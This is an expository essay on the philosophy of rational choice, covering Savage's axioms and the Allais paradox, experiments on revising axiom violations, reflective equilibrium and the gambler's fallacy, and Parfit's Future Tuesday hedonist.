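Both theorems derive numbers from preferences and, like Talia's arithmetic, do not establish whether the outcomes with high numbers are worth having. For example, suppose a paperclip maximiser prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected number of paperclips, so that its utility for n paperclips is n.

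Its preferences are complete and transitive because any two numbers are comparable and "at least as great as" is transitive. For independence, let A, B and C yield a, b and c paperclips on average. If a ≥ b, then

p × a + (1 − p) × c ≥ p × b + (1 − p) × c,

since both sides contain the same amount from C. If a = 40, b = 30 and c = 1,000, for instance, an even chance of A or C is worth 520 paperclips and an even chance of B or C is worth 515. Continuity holds too. A certain 40 paperclips lies between 10 and 100, and it is exactly as good as a lottery with a 2/3 chance of 10 and a 1/3 chance of 100. The machine satisfies P2 because any paperclips that two acts would both yield if E fails cancel out of the comparison. Savage's remaining axioms hold as well if the machine has a probability for every event and can divide events finely enough, for example by imagining extra coin tosses.

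None of these steps depends on what paperclips are. A machine that wanted as few of them as possible would pass in the same way, and so would one that wanted to save as many lives as possible. Like the efficient Talia, all three can be perfectly coherent without being able to justify their goals.

### Lunch in Paris

Savage presented his axioms at a symposium on risk in Paris in May 1952. Maurice Allais, a French economist who rejected the theory, put two hypothetical choices to him during a lunch break. Savage later published them with prizes in dollars, which would be worth roughly ten times as much in 2020. The first choice was between these gambles:

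- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000, and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

The other choice was between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and an 89 per cent chance of nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 and a 90 per cent chance of nothing.

Savage immediately preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He expected many readers to do the same, and he had a plausible explanation. When a large fortune is certain, a chance of a much larger one does not seem to make up for even a small risk of getting nothing. Between Gambles 3 and 4, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so people choose the bigger prize.

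No utility function fits these two preferences. Let n, m and h be the utilities of nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000. If Gamble 1 has the greater expected utility in the first choice, then

m > 0.10h + 0.89m + 0.01n.

Subtracting 0.89m from both sides leaves 0.11m > 0.10h + 0.01n. If Gamble 4 has the greater expected utility in the other choice, then

0.10h + 0.90n > 0.11m + 0.89n.

Subtracting 0.89n from both sides leaves 0.10h + 0.01n > 0.11m, which contradicts the previous result.

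Savage's problem was inconsistency rather than too much caution. Expected utility theory permits caution in both choices or boldness in both, but not his combination of the two. If n is 0 and h is 1, someone for whom $500,000 is worth 0.95 will take Gambles 1 and 3, because 0.11 × 0.95 = 0.1045, which is more than 0.10. A bolder person for whom it is worth 0.8 will take Gambles 2 and 4, because 0.11 × 0.8 = 0.088, which is less than 0.10.

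### One hundred tickets

Savage thought that someone who has tentatively accepted a theory of rational choice must examine the cases where it seems to lead him astray. He must then decide by reflection whether to keep his first impression or accept what the theory implies, a procedure close to the search for reflective equilibrium. To reflect on Allais's gambles, Savage imagined them as a lottery with one hundred tickets:

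| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, the choice of gamble makes no difference in either situation. Savage therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. Both situations came down to whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He consulted his "purely personal taste" and found that he would keep the gift. So he still preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but he now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that in reversing this preference he had "corrected an error", though he still felt some attraction to his original choices.

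The table alone did not determine which preference Savage should reverse, because P2 only requires the two choices to match. He could equally have satisfied it by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, as a person with more taste for risk would have done.

### The case for the first choices

Allais thought Savage had been right at lunch. The one chance in a hundred of getting nothing matters more in the first choice, because it removes the certainty of winning something. In the other choice, the chooser will probably get nothing whichever gamble he takes, so a slightly higher risk of that is worth accepting for a chance at five times as much money. On this reading, the last column of the table is relevant after all, because it determines whether the chooser has a safe option.

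The philosopher Lara Buchak developed this thought into a theory in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She holds that a rational agent may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread, as well as how good and how likely each one is. The agent evaluates a gamble by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability p of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. An agent who dislikes risk might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that are not certain.

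Let nothing be worth 0, $500,000 be worth 0.5, and $2,500,000 be worth 1, and let r(p) = p². The four gambles then have these values:

- Gamble 1: 0.5.
- Gamble 2: 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.495.
- Gamble 3: 0.11² × 0.5 = 0.006.
- Gamble 4: 0.10² × 1 = 0.01.

This agent prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as Savage did at lunch. She follows a definite rule, and her preferences are transitive. She is incoherent only if coherence requires independence, which is the point in dispute.

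Her rule has an awkward consequence. Suppose she learns, before choosing between Gambles 1 and 2, that the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. Gamble 1 is still worth 0.5 to her, but Gamble 2 now gives her ten chances in eleven of the top prize, which she values at (10/11)², or about 0.83. She would choose Gamble 2. If she learned instead that the winning ticket was among the rest, she would be indifferent. So she prefers Gamble 1 even though learning which group the ticket is in could never make her favour it. She is like a businessman who refuses to buy the property although he would buy it whoever won.

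Savage would regard this as plainly irrational. Buchak's agent can answer that she must choose before she knows anything about the ticket, and that she values Gamble 1 for being safe whichever ticket comes up. They disagree about whether the value of a gamble is just the sum of what it contributes in each possible case, and neither has misunderstood the probabilities or miscalculated. So far, appealing to the axioms only restates Savage's side.

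### What kind of error Savage corrected

Savage was somewhat uneasy about the word "error". He granted that in one important sense preferences are subjective and cannot be mistaken, but he thought they could be mistaken in a "more subtle" sense, which he illustrated with an example. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the bill to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio.

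Dietrich and colleagues point out that the car and the gambles probably involve the same psychological effect, in which a difference looks smaller next to a large quantity than next to nothing. Allais's wording makes it easy to compare a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing with an 89 per cent chance, which look almost the same. The table of tickets makes it easy to compare one losing ticket with none. But Savage doesn't explain why the second comparison is the correct one. The car buyer may be too careless with $93.85 when he is spending thousands, or too fussy about it at other times.

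They then look for a mistake in what Savage did at lunch that almost anyone would recognise as one, and find none. Allais had told him every prize and probability, and Savage did not misread them, miscalculate, or act against his better judgement. At most, he failed to ask himself what he would prefer if the winning ticket were among the first eleven. If he had asked, he would only have discovered a second preference that conflicted with the one he had.

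Their reconstruction of how Savage got from one preference to the other relies on Broome's account of reasoning, in which people can reason their way to new attitudes but cannot reason old ones away. At first, Savage prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Looking at the table, he finds that he prefers Gamble 3 assuming one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, and is indifferent otherwise. From this he reasons to an overall preference for Gamble 3, which contradicts his earlier one. When he considers the two together, the older preference disappears. He notices that it has gone rather than inferring that it should go, much as he elsewhere described finding that one of three cyclic preferences was "not a preference at all".

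According to Dietrich and colleagues, Savage lost his older preference because he approved of the table as a way of seeing the problem. This is unsurprising, since he had built his theory out of such tables. Someone without that attachment could agree with every step and then lose the new preference instead, or find that the old one came back when she reread Allais's version. The table also shows that the losing tickets in Gamble 3 would lose in Gamble 4, which Allais's description doesn't mention. This overlap makes no difference on Savage's theory, but a critic need not accept that.

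They conclude that Savage's story shows how a person can reason his way to satisfying an axiom, but not that other people who violate it are mistaken by their own standards. They are criticizing economists who treat such violations as errors people would want corrected, and who use this to justify policies that nudge people towards different choices.

### Gilboa's definition

If no outside standard can settle whether Savage made an error at lunch, we could let him decide. The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed roughly this in 2010. In the wording that Dietrich and colleagues quote, behaviour is rational for a given person if, "when confronted with the analysis of her behaviour", she does not wish to change it.

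By this definition, Savage's original choices were irrational for him, but they would be rational for an agent like Buchak's, who could study the table of tickets and still not want to change them. Because simple experiments so easily refute decision theories as descriptions of behaviour, Gilboa suggested that theorists "preach" the classical theory instead and see whether people want to follow it. If people hear the argument and change their choices, the theory has succeeded as a standard for them.

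### Experiments on accepting and revising the axioms

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had already tried something like this in 1974. They gave 29 people Allais's choices, and 59 per cent violated P2 by making the same combination of choices as Savage. The others obeyed it by taking the less risky gamble both times. Those who had violated the axiom then read a defence of it by a fictional Dr S, and the others read a case for Allais's choices by a fictional Dr A. When the participants chose again, most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S.

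With so few people and no real money at stake, this is weak evidence. If the result held up, Gilboa would have to conclude that for most people the sure-thing principle is not a requirement of rationality. Dietrich and colleagues think Savage would have rejected that conclusion, because he regarded the principle as something like a law of logic, and people can fail to see the force of such a law.

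Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a larger test with real payments. They recruited 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, and began by explaining six axioms using coloured circles in place of lotteries. For each axiom, participants decided whether to have it determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves. To check that people were not just agreeing to everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C rather than A. Participants adopted the real axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the opposites about 10 per cent of the time.

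They then made 33 choices among lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The experimenters had selected these choices to provoke violations. Of those who had adopted independence, 75 per cent violated it at least once, and 43 per cent of those who had adopted transitivity violated it. Across all the questions, people who had adopted an axiom were no less likely to violate it than people who had not.

In the final stage, participants saw each conflict on a screen, with the axiom they had adopted beside the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both, or leave everything alone. The results varied with the axiom:

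| Axiom | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| The six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The remaining participants made some other change, which usually left them inconsistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake when the person revises something to remove it. When people did revise, they usually kept the axiom and changed their choices, as Savage had. This seems to support those who urge people to follow the axioms.

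The evidence for independence is weaker, since nearly half of the conflicts with it remained after participants reconsidered their choices. The experimenters also ran an online version with 500 people that concentrated on independence. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 per cent of conflicts, and changed them to fit its deliberately absurd opposite in the same proportion. If people are as willing to correct themselves towards a silly rule as towards a sensible one, their corrections are poor evidence that the sensible rule is right. The online participants may have paid less attention, but those with above-average scores on a test of careful thinking were about as likely to drop independence as to change their choices, while those with lower scores more often deferred to the axiom.

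Savage's own case is closest to an axiom called branch independence in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study. Under this axiom, replacing a part that two lotteries share should not reverse a person's preference between them. Nielsen and Rehbeck had only 22 violations of it. Participants changed their choices in 55 per cent of these and left the conflict unresolved in 41 per cent, and nobody dropped the axiom. These results support Savage, but they come from a single question.

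Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They found that people corrected themselves towards the real axioms more than towards the opposites only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter rule requires that someone who picks p from three options still pick p when one of the others is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the finding for this rule, with smaller effects. For independence and branch independence, they found no robust evidence that people regard their violations as mistakes. They add that more recent experiments have reproduced Slovic and Tversky's result.

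This may be because people understand independence and reject it, as Allais did, or because they don't see that they have violated it. Bayle and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since the axioms that involve mixing lotteries are harder to follow. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on the question since Gilboa raised it. The experiments support transitivity as a standard that people hold themselves to, but the dispute between Savage and Allais over independence remains largely unresolved until someone can separate the two explanations.

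### Agents that cannot examine their choices

The difference between rejecting an analysis and failing to follow it also matters for Gilboa's definition, which treats the two alike. A person who doesn't understand the table of tickets and a person who understands it but disagrees will both keep their original choices, so both count as rational.

Suppose a trading program has the traveller's cyclic preferences and pays $10 for each swap until its account is empty. It cannot take in an analysis of its trades, so no analysis could lead it to change them. Taken literally, Gilboa's definition makes the program rational. We could say instead that the definition only covers agents that can consider an analysis, which would make the program arational, like a thermostat. But the program ranks tickets and money, at least as much as any simple agent does, and its trades leave it worse off by that ranking.

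Suppose we give the program a second component that reviews its trades, finds the cycle and registers a preference for stopping. On Gilboa's test, its trading is now irrational. If an engineer then removes the component, the program goes on making the same trades, but they no longer count as irrational. Removing a system's ability to detect what it is doing should not make it any less irrational.

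Asking what the program would want if it could follow the analysis would not repair the definition, because a program with that ability would be a different program, and the answer would depend on how we imagined it. It would correct an Allais choice if we gave it Savage's trust in tables, but not if we gave it Buchak's attitude to risk.

Gilboa's test is reasonable for his purpose, which was to find out when decision theorists have useful advice to give. But the test doesn't show what is wrong with a program that cannot respond to advice. A coherence axiom such as transitivity applies to the program whether or not it can examine itself, so we can use it to identify the fault in the cyclic trades.

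Neither approach gives grounds for faulting a paperclip maximiser that can examine its own choices. Its preferences satisfy the axioms, so it would have nothing to correct if a decision theorist took it through the theorems and the table of tickets. Even if the analysis included the objection that paperclips are not worth the trouble, the machine could understand the objection and still not wish to change anything, which would be enough to make it rational by Gilboa's definition.

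## A gambler whose mistaken rule survives reflection

Gilboa's test leaves the verdict to the agent. Many philosophers accept a more demanding test of the same kind, which is whether she has reached reflective equilibrium between her principles and her particular judgements. An agent who has reached it can say a good deal in defence of her views, but a roulette player may be able to reach it with a false rule.

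### Rules and inferences that correct each other

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s while working on a problem of David Hume's. The problem is what justifies expecting tomorrow's bread to nourish people, as bread has so far, when there is no contradiction in supposing that it will poison them. Goodman thought nobody could have a guarantee, so he looked instead at how people justify deductive inferences. They defend an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and they give up a rule if it leads to inferences they cannot accept. Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, quote his conclusion that in this agreement between rules and inferences "lies the only justification needed for either". Goodman admitted that the procedure looks circular, but he thought the circle was virtuous.

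Suppose a farmer starts with the rule that whatever has always happened will go on happening. The rule fits her expectation that bread will nourish her tomorrow. It also implies that the candle she lit at seven, which has burned every minute since, will still be burning next week. She can't accept that, so she amends the rule to exclude things that run out. She also expects her well to give water all summer, as it always has, but her new pump draws water faster than the rain replaces it, so this expectation conflicts with the amended rule. She trusts the amended rule more than the well, so this time she keeps the rule and changes the expectation. When no conflicts remain, she has reached equilibrium.

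John Rawls gave the method its name and applied it to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from considered judgements, which a person makes calmly and without a stake in the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes him as saying that people have such judgements "at all levels of generality", from particular situations up to first principles. So neither judgements about cases nor judgements about principles automatically outrank the other.

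### The gambler's rule

The philosopher Stich and the psychologist Nisbett asked which rules pass Goodman's test. One of their cases is a roulette player who has been losing on the same number all evening. He bets on it more and more doggedly because he follows the rule that, in a fair game, an outcome is more likely after n + 1 failures in a row than after n.

The rule is false, though its appeal is easy to see. The chance of throwing no six in 20 throws of a fair die is (5/6)^20, or about 2.6 per cent, so anyone about to make 20 throws can be confident of seeing a six. But that forecast covers all 20 throws, and someone who has already made 19 without a six still has a 5/6 chance of missing on the last.

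A player might believe the rule while playing but drop it on reflection, so Stich and Nisbett also cite Henry Coppée, who endorsed it in a logic textbook. Coppée was a professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania when the book first appeared. In the revised edition of 1874, he wrote that if a face of the dice has failed to appear in very many throws, its chances grow until they are close to certainty: "It must come".

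Another of their cases concerns medical evidence. Of 664 patients who received a treatment, 581 recovered, and of 328 untreated patients, 287 recovered. The recovery rate is 87.5 per cent in both groups, so these figures give no reason to think the treatment works. Many people conclude that it does, and defend this by pointing to the large number of treated patients who recovered.

There was good evidence that people reason in these ways, but much less that they would endorse the rules after reflection. Stich and Nisbett admit that some of their cases rest heavily on anecdote and conjecture. Coppée's case is probably enough for their purpose, though. If a person's rules and inferences need only agree with each other to be justified, even one reflective person with a bad rule is a problem for the account.

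### Did reaching equilibrium justify him?

A defender of Goodman could deny that the gambler's equilibrium is stable. Stich and Nisbett found that they could often talk people out of the rule by asking whether earlier throws causally influence later ones. People agreed that earlier throws don't, and then could not explain how the chances could change. If the gambler already believed that earlier throws have no influence, his rule conflicted with his own beliefs all along and he had not noticed.

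Stich and Nisbett reply that argument can also lead people away from the correct view. They got a few people to doubt it by pointing out that a fair coin should produce about as many tails as heads in the long run, so tails seem more likely after a run of heads. They stopped before converting anyone, for moral reasons. They saw no reason why a valid rule should be easier to teach than an invalid one that sounds plausible, and suspected that some invalid rules would be easier to teach.

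These two arguments are not equally good. If a coin lands heads ten times and the next 1,000 tosses split evenly, there will be 510 heads in 1,010 tosses, which is 50.5 per cent. The proportion approaches a half without any extra tails. Someone who kept reflecting might or might not work this out, and Goodman's account does not clearly require him to.

The defender could also insist that the rule is justified for the gambler because he has nothing beyond his own reflection to appeal to. Stich and Nisbett find this bizarre and point out that he could ask an expert. They considered defining a justified rule as one that fits the reflective practice of our society's experts on inference. This would make the gambler's rule unjustified, but it would also mean that anyone who knowingly disagreed with the experts was contradicting himself, by saying that a rule both does and does not fit what the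 experts accept. People who defy experts are often foolish, but they don't usually contradict themselves in this way.

Stich and Nisbett therefore propose that calling a rule justified means that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker considers appropriate. They accept that some disputes about whom to trust could then not be resolved rationally, and compare these to political disputes. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich later argued more broadly that we cannot use reflective equilibrium to decide which of several ways of thinking to adopt.

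Their proposal concedes too much to the gambler, who can simply choose Coppée as his authority. It also doesn't explain why the experts are worth trusting about dice, which is that dice behave as the experts expect. If the gambler recorded the throws that followed long runs without a six, he would find that about a sixth of them were sixes. His rule and his bets may agree perfectly, so he can be structurally rational, but he is ignoring evidence he could easily collect. Equilibrium is some credit to him because it shows that he has been careful with his own opinions, but it doesn't show that he has responded well to the evidence.

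### Cohen's defence of ordinary reasoning

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used reflective equilibrium to argue that no experiment could show that ordinary adults are systematically irrational. Brun (2009), in *Wer hat ein Problem mit irrationalen Präferenzen?* ("Who has a problem with irrational preferences?"), reconstructs the argument for decision theory.

Noam Chomsky had distinguished a speaker's competence, her implicit knowledge of the rules of her language, from her performance, which can go wrong when she is tired or distracted. Cohen thought people had a similar competence for reasoning. To describe it, a theorist collects their judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that fit, and discards slips and inconsistencies. Cohen thought a theorist justifies a theory of how people *ought* to reason in the same way, so the two theories have to agree. If people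 regularly violate a theory of rationality, the fault must then lie in their performance, the experiment or the theory, and not in their competence.

On this view, if the gambler has made a mistake, it must be a slip. That is hard to believe of Coppée, who set out the rule in a textbook.

Brun's main objection is that a theory of rational choice can aim at better decisions than our competence produces, and doesn't have to describe that competence. It would be absurd to tell English speakers that they are all wrong to say "better" and should say "gooder" because it is more regular. Criticizing how people choose is not absurd in this way. In one experiment, people chose between a cheap restaurant and a more expensive one with better food. When the experimenters added a third restaurant, with the same food as the cheap one at a slightly higher price, hardly anyone wanted it, but more people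 preferred the cheap one to the one with better food. Someone who calls this shift irrational may be wrong, but the claim makes sense.

Brun suspects that by "rationality" Cohen meant a natural capacity all normal adults share to form preferences and beliefs. Decision theorists usually mean an ideal that they themselves find hard to live up to. People could have the full capacity and still fall short of parts of the ideal.

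### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Cohen's procedure also leaves out arguments from outside the judgements he wants to systematise. Norman Daniels explained in 1979 what such arguments add, developing Rawls's distinction between narrow and wide equilibrium. In narrow equilibrium, a person's judgements fit her principles. In wide equilibrium, she has also compared her principles with rival ones and weighed the arguments for each. These arguments draw on background theories, such as theories of what persons are or how societies work. Her judgements, principles and background theories must all fit together, and she may revise any of them.

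The gambler can reach narrow equilibrium just by checking his rule against the bets he approves of. Wide equilibrium also requires him to compare his rule with the rival rule that the chances stay the same on every spin, and to weigh the reasons for each. The rival rule fits what he believes about physical objects, while his own seems to require the wheel's past results to affect later ones. Brun concludes that the gambler is at most a counterexample to narrow equilibrium. He adds that Stich and Nisbett themselves relied on background theories when they asked people about causes.

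Stich later dismissed the difference between narrow and wide equilibrium as "bells and whistles". He is right that wider reflection doesn't guarantee that the gambler will give up his rule, since he could revise his beliefs about roulette wheels instead. But he would then need an account of how past results affect a wheel's next spin, and it would have to fit everything else he believes about metal and wood, which makes the rule much harder to keep.

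A betting program might have the gambler's rule and correct any bet that breaks it, but be unable to formulate the rule that the chances stay the same or weigh an argument for it. Such a program could reach narrow equilibrium at most, because checking more bets, however quickly, would only show whether they fit the rule it already has. Its narrowness lies in what it counts as relevant, and the same would be true of a system that could adjust its plans to its final goal but could not compare that goal with another. An agent with coherent but monstrous values might reach narrow equilibrium just as easily.

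### A model of the adjustment

Critics have often complained that "equilibrium" is only a metaphor. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, answered with a model that a computer can run. It contains a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, with a fixed list of which sentences imply which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They may conflict in ways she has not noticed, but she never accepts a sentence together with its negation. A theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool, and its content is everything that follows from them. The model scores a combination of commitments and theory by a weighted sum:

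Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. Account is high when the theory's content matches the commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles have many consequences. Faithfulness is high when the person keeps most of the commitments she started with. She first chooses the theory that gives the highest Z for her commitments, then the commitments that give the highest Z for that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always stops, because Z rises with every change and there are only finitely many combinations.

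Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven unnamed sentences. The same pattern of implications fits a dispute about chance. Two of the sentences are general rules:

- Independence: in a fair game, earlier results never change the chances.
- The overdue rule: the longer anything fails to happen, the more likely it becomes.

The other five are verdicts about particular cases:

| Verdict | Independence | Overdue rule |
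|---|---|---|
| Tables: a run at one table does not affect the next table | implies it | leaves it open |
| Coin: after five heads, tails is no more likely than before | implies it | contradicts it |
| Roulette: after a run of black, red is at least as likely as before | implies it | implies it |
| Dice: after fifty throws without a six, a six is more likely than before | contradicts it | implies it |
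| Lift: the longer the wait for a lift, the more likely it is to come in the next minute | leaves it open | implies it |

Stich and Nisbett accept the reasoning about lifts, provided the lift is working. They suspect that the gambler's fallacy comes from extending that reasoning to cases where it doesn't apply.

Anna starts with the overdue rule and the verdicts on tables, the coin and roulette. She has not noticed that her rule contradicts her verdict on the coin. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, as in the original example. Account is 1 − (p/7)², where p is the sum of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that Anna has not accepted. Systematicity is 1 for any theory with a single principle. Faithfulness is also 1 until she changes her commitments.

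If Anna adopts the overdue rule as her theory, it contradicts her verdict on the coin and does not imply her verdict on tables. It also has three consequences that she has not accepted: the verdicts on dice and the lift, and the denial of independence. The penalties come to 1 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.9, so account is 1 − (2.9/7)² = 0.828 and

Z = 0.35 × 0.828 + 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.940.

Independence contradicts only Anna's belief in the overdue rule. It also implies two claims she has not accepted, namely independence itself and the denial of the verdict on dice. The penalties total 1.6, account is 0.948, and Z is 0.982. No other theory has a higher Z, so she adopts independence.

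She now revises her commitments. If she accepts everything that independence implies, including that the overdue rule is false, account rises to 1. Faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/7)² = 0.980 because she has reversed one of her original commitments, and Z is 0.998. If she accepted the rest but kept the overdue rule, Z would be only 0.993, so she gives the rule up. After that, no change would raise Z.

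If faithfulness had a weight of 0.35 and account a weight of 0.1, the two scores would change places and Anna would keep the overdue rule alongside a theory that contradicts it. Beisbart and colleagues would not call this an equilibrium, because they also require the commitments to be consistent with the theory. They leave open whether the method, the topic or the person should determine the weights.

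Ben starts with independence and the verdicts on roulette, dice and the lift. His position mirrors Anna's, so the same arithmetic leads him to reject independence and adopt the overdue rule, and he also finishes with a score of 0.998. The model compares his rule with its rival only by how simple each is and how well each fits what he already accepts. It has no way to include a separate argument about causes, and Beisbart and colleagues describe it as a model of narrow equilibrium.

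They suggest that one could widen it by adding a fixed background theory that neither the commitments nor the principles may contradict. This would stop Ben from adopting the overdue rule, but only if his background theory already included the claim that earlier throws don't influence later ones.

### Whether different starting points converge

Someone who begins with all five verdicts and neither rule could end up with either rule. Both outcomes score the same, and the model chooses between them at random. If she ends up with independence, she also drops her verdict about lifts. That verdict is true and consistent with independence, but the model penalises a commitment that the theory doesn't imply.

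Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random sets of commitments on the same seven sentences. In 95 per cent of the runs, it ended with the highest score available from that starting point. In 75 per cent of those runs, the theory implied all of the person's final commitments and nothing else. When they returned to their original examples and varied the weights at random, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. So the process usually reaches the best result available from a given starting point, but this doesn't show that it brings people with different starting points together.

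Later simulations tested that more directly. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found that the model increases agreement without leading everyone to the same result, and concluded that reflective equilibrium allows several justified positions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model in which every individual is certain to reach equilibrium. It was surprisingly hard to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how people deliberated. These findings are compatible, since people can move closer together and still hold many different positions. Because the models are simplified, they are weak evidence of how often real people would agree. Still, Ben cannot be sure from these results that more reflection of the same kind would lead him to Anna's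 view.

### Whether preferences or axioms should give way

Decision theorists appeal to reflective equilibrium when experiments show that people regularly violate the axioms. Some conclude that the axioms need revising, because a theory of rationality has to respect what people accept. Others reply that the axioms are norms and the experiments only show how often people break them. Brun argues that appealing to reflective equilibrium cannot decide between these views.

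Part of the difficulty is that people mean different things by reflective equilibrium. In Cohen's version, judgements about cases have priority, and a theorist may correct them only to remove slips and inconsistencies. Brun prefers a version that Catherine Elgin developed from Goodman's, in which background theories count and any element can change. Elgin's version also requires more than coherence, so a fairy tale would not be justified merely by being consistent. A person's starting commitments have some initial credibility, and she can revise any of them but cannot discard them all at once.

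People also disagree, often without noticing, about what has to fit the axioms. Brun says that people's judgements about which preferences are rational have to fit them, and these judgements can differ from the preferences themselves. A smoker may prefer to light another cigarette and judge that preference irrational. Most of the experiments record what people prefer. Nielsen and Rehbeck came closer to recording judgements by asking people whether they wanted to follow the axioms.

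The axioms can be compared with judgements only if there are rules for applying them. Brun uses the example of Alf, a polite guest whose host offers him a choice of two pieces of fruit and will take the one he leaves. Alf picks a large apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and the small apple over the large one. These choices form a cycle if taking the large apple counts as the same option each time. But taking it is rude only when the host is left with the small apple. If taking it rudely and taking it politely count as different options, the cycle disappears.

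In the same way, someone who sides with Allais can say that winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune is worse than just winning nothing. Her preferences may then satisfy expected utility theory. But if she can redescribe the options however she likes, no pattern of choice can violate the theory. So whether the experiments count against the axioms depends on which differences between options are allowed to matter.

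Even with all this settled, the method sets only loose limits. A theory that rejected nearly all our judgements about rational preference would be about something else, just as a theory on which people should always prefer whatever is easiest to get would be about convenience. But there is no fixed number of judgements that a theory must preserve. Savage could give up a preference to save his axiom. A theory that takes disappointment into account preserves more of our initial judgements in cases like Allais's, but it applies less generally. Which is better depends partly on what we want from a theory of choice.

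Brun thinks we need claims about rationality itself to go further. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn discusses one such claim, that if people typically fail to follow a norm of rationality, this counts against the norm. The same claim about morality is implausible, since widespread lying is no argument against honesty. It is more plausible for rationality because we interpret what other people do by assuming they are mostly rational. But people can be mostly rational and still make some mistakes regularly, so this assumption doesn't show which axioms are sound.

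It also matters how firmly people hold the theory they use to correct someone. In disputes about preference, hardly anyone proposes to revise probability theory, so few people defend the gambler. The axioms of preference aren't settled in the same way, because they are what the dispute is about.

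## A hedonist who does not care about future Tuesdays

Coherence axioms limit how an agent may combine preferences, but they do not rule out any single preference. David Hume also thought that no single preference could go against reason. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not "contrary to reason" for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, to accept his own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort, or to choose what he admits is the lesser of two goods for himself.

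Hume argued that reasoning discovers what is true or false, and that a preference, unlike a belief, can be neither. People do call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a false belief, as when someone hears the cat and fears a burglar, or when it leads them to choose means that won't work. Hume thought that even then the fault lay in the belief.

On this view, Talia is not irrational as long as she has her facts right about the lawn. Parfit's best-known counterexample is a man who has all his facts right but whose preferences still look absurd.

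### Parfit's hedonist

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a hedonist who cares greatly and equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except those on Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar.

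If someone asks the hedonist why he prefers the agony, he can only answer that it will be on a Tuesday. Parfit says that this is no reason, and that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

The argument allows many odd desires. Parfit loves cold showers and others hate them, and neither attitude is irrational. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of wanting there to be parsley on the moon and calls this desire an excellent whim. Someone may even have a reason to choose the worse of two pains, perhaps as a penance or to toughen himself, but the hedonist has no such reason.

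Parfit argues against Hume that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. A desire can therefore be irrational without being false, if it gives the person who has it no reason to act. He uses "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", which Scanlon later treated as a wider category than irrationality. He also thinks desires can be irrational to different degrees. He regards the difference as trivial if Hume's followers dislike the word but agree that some desires give no good reason for acting.

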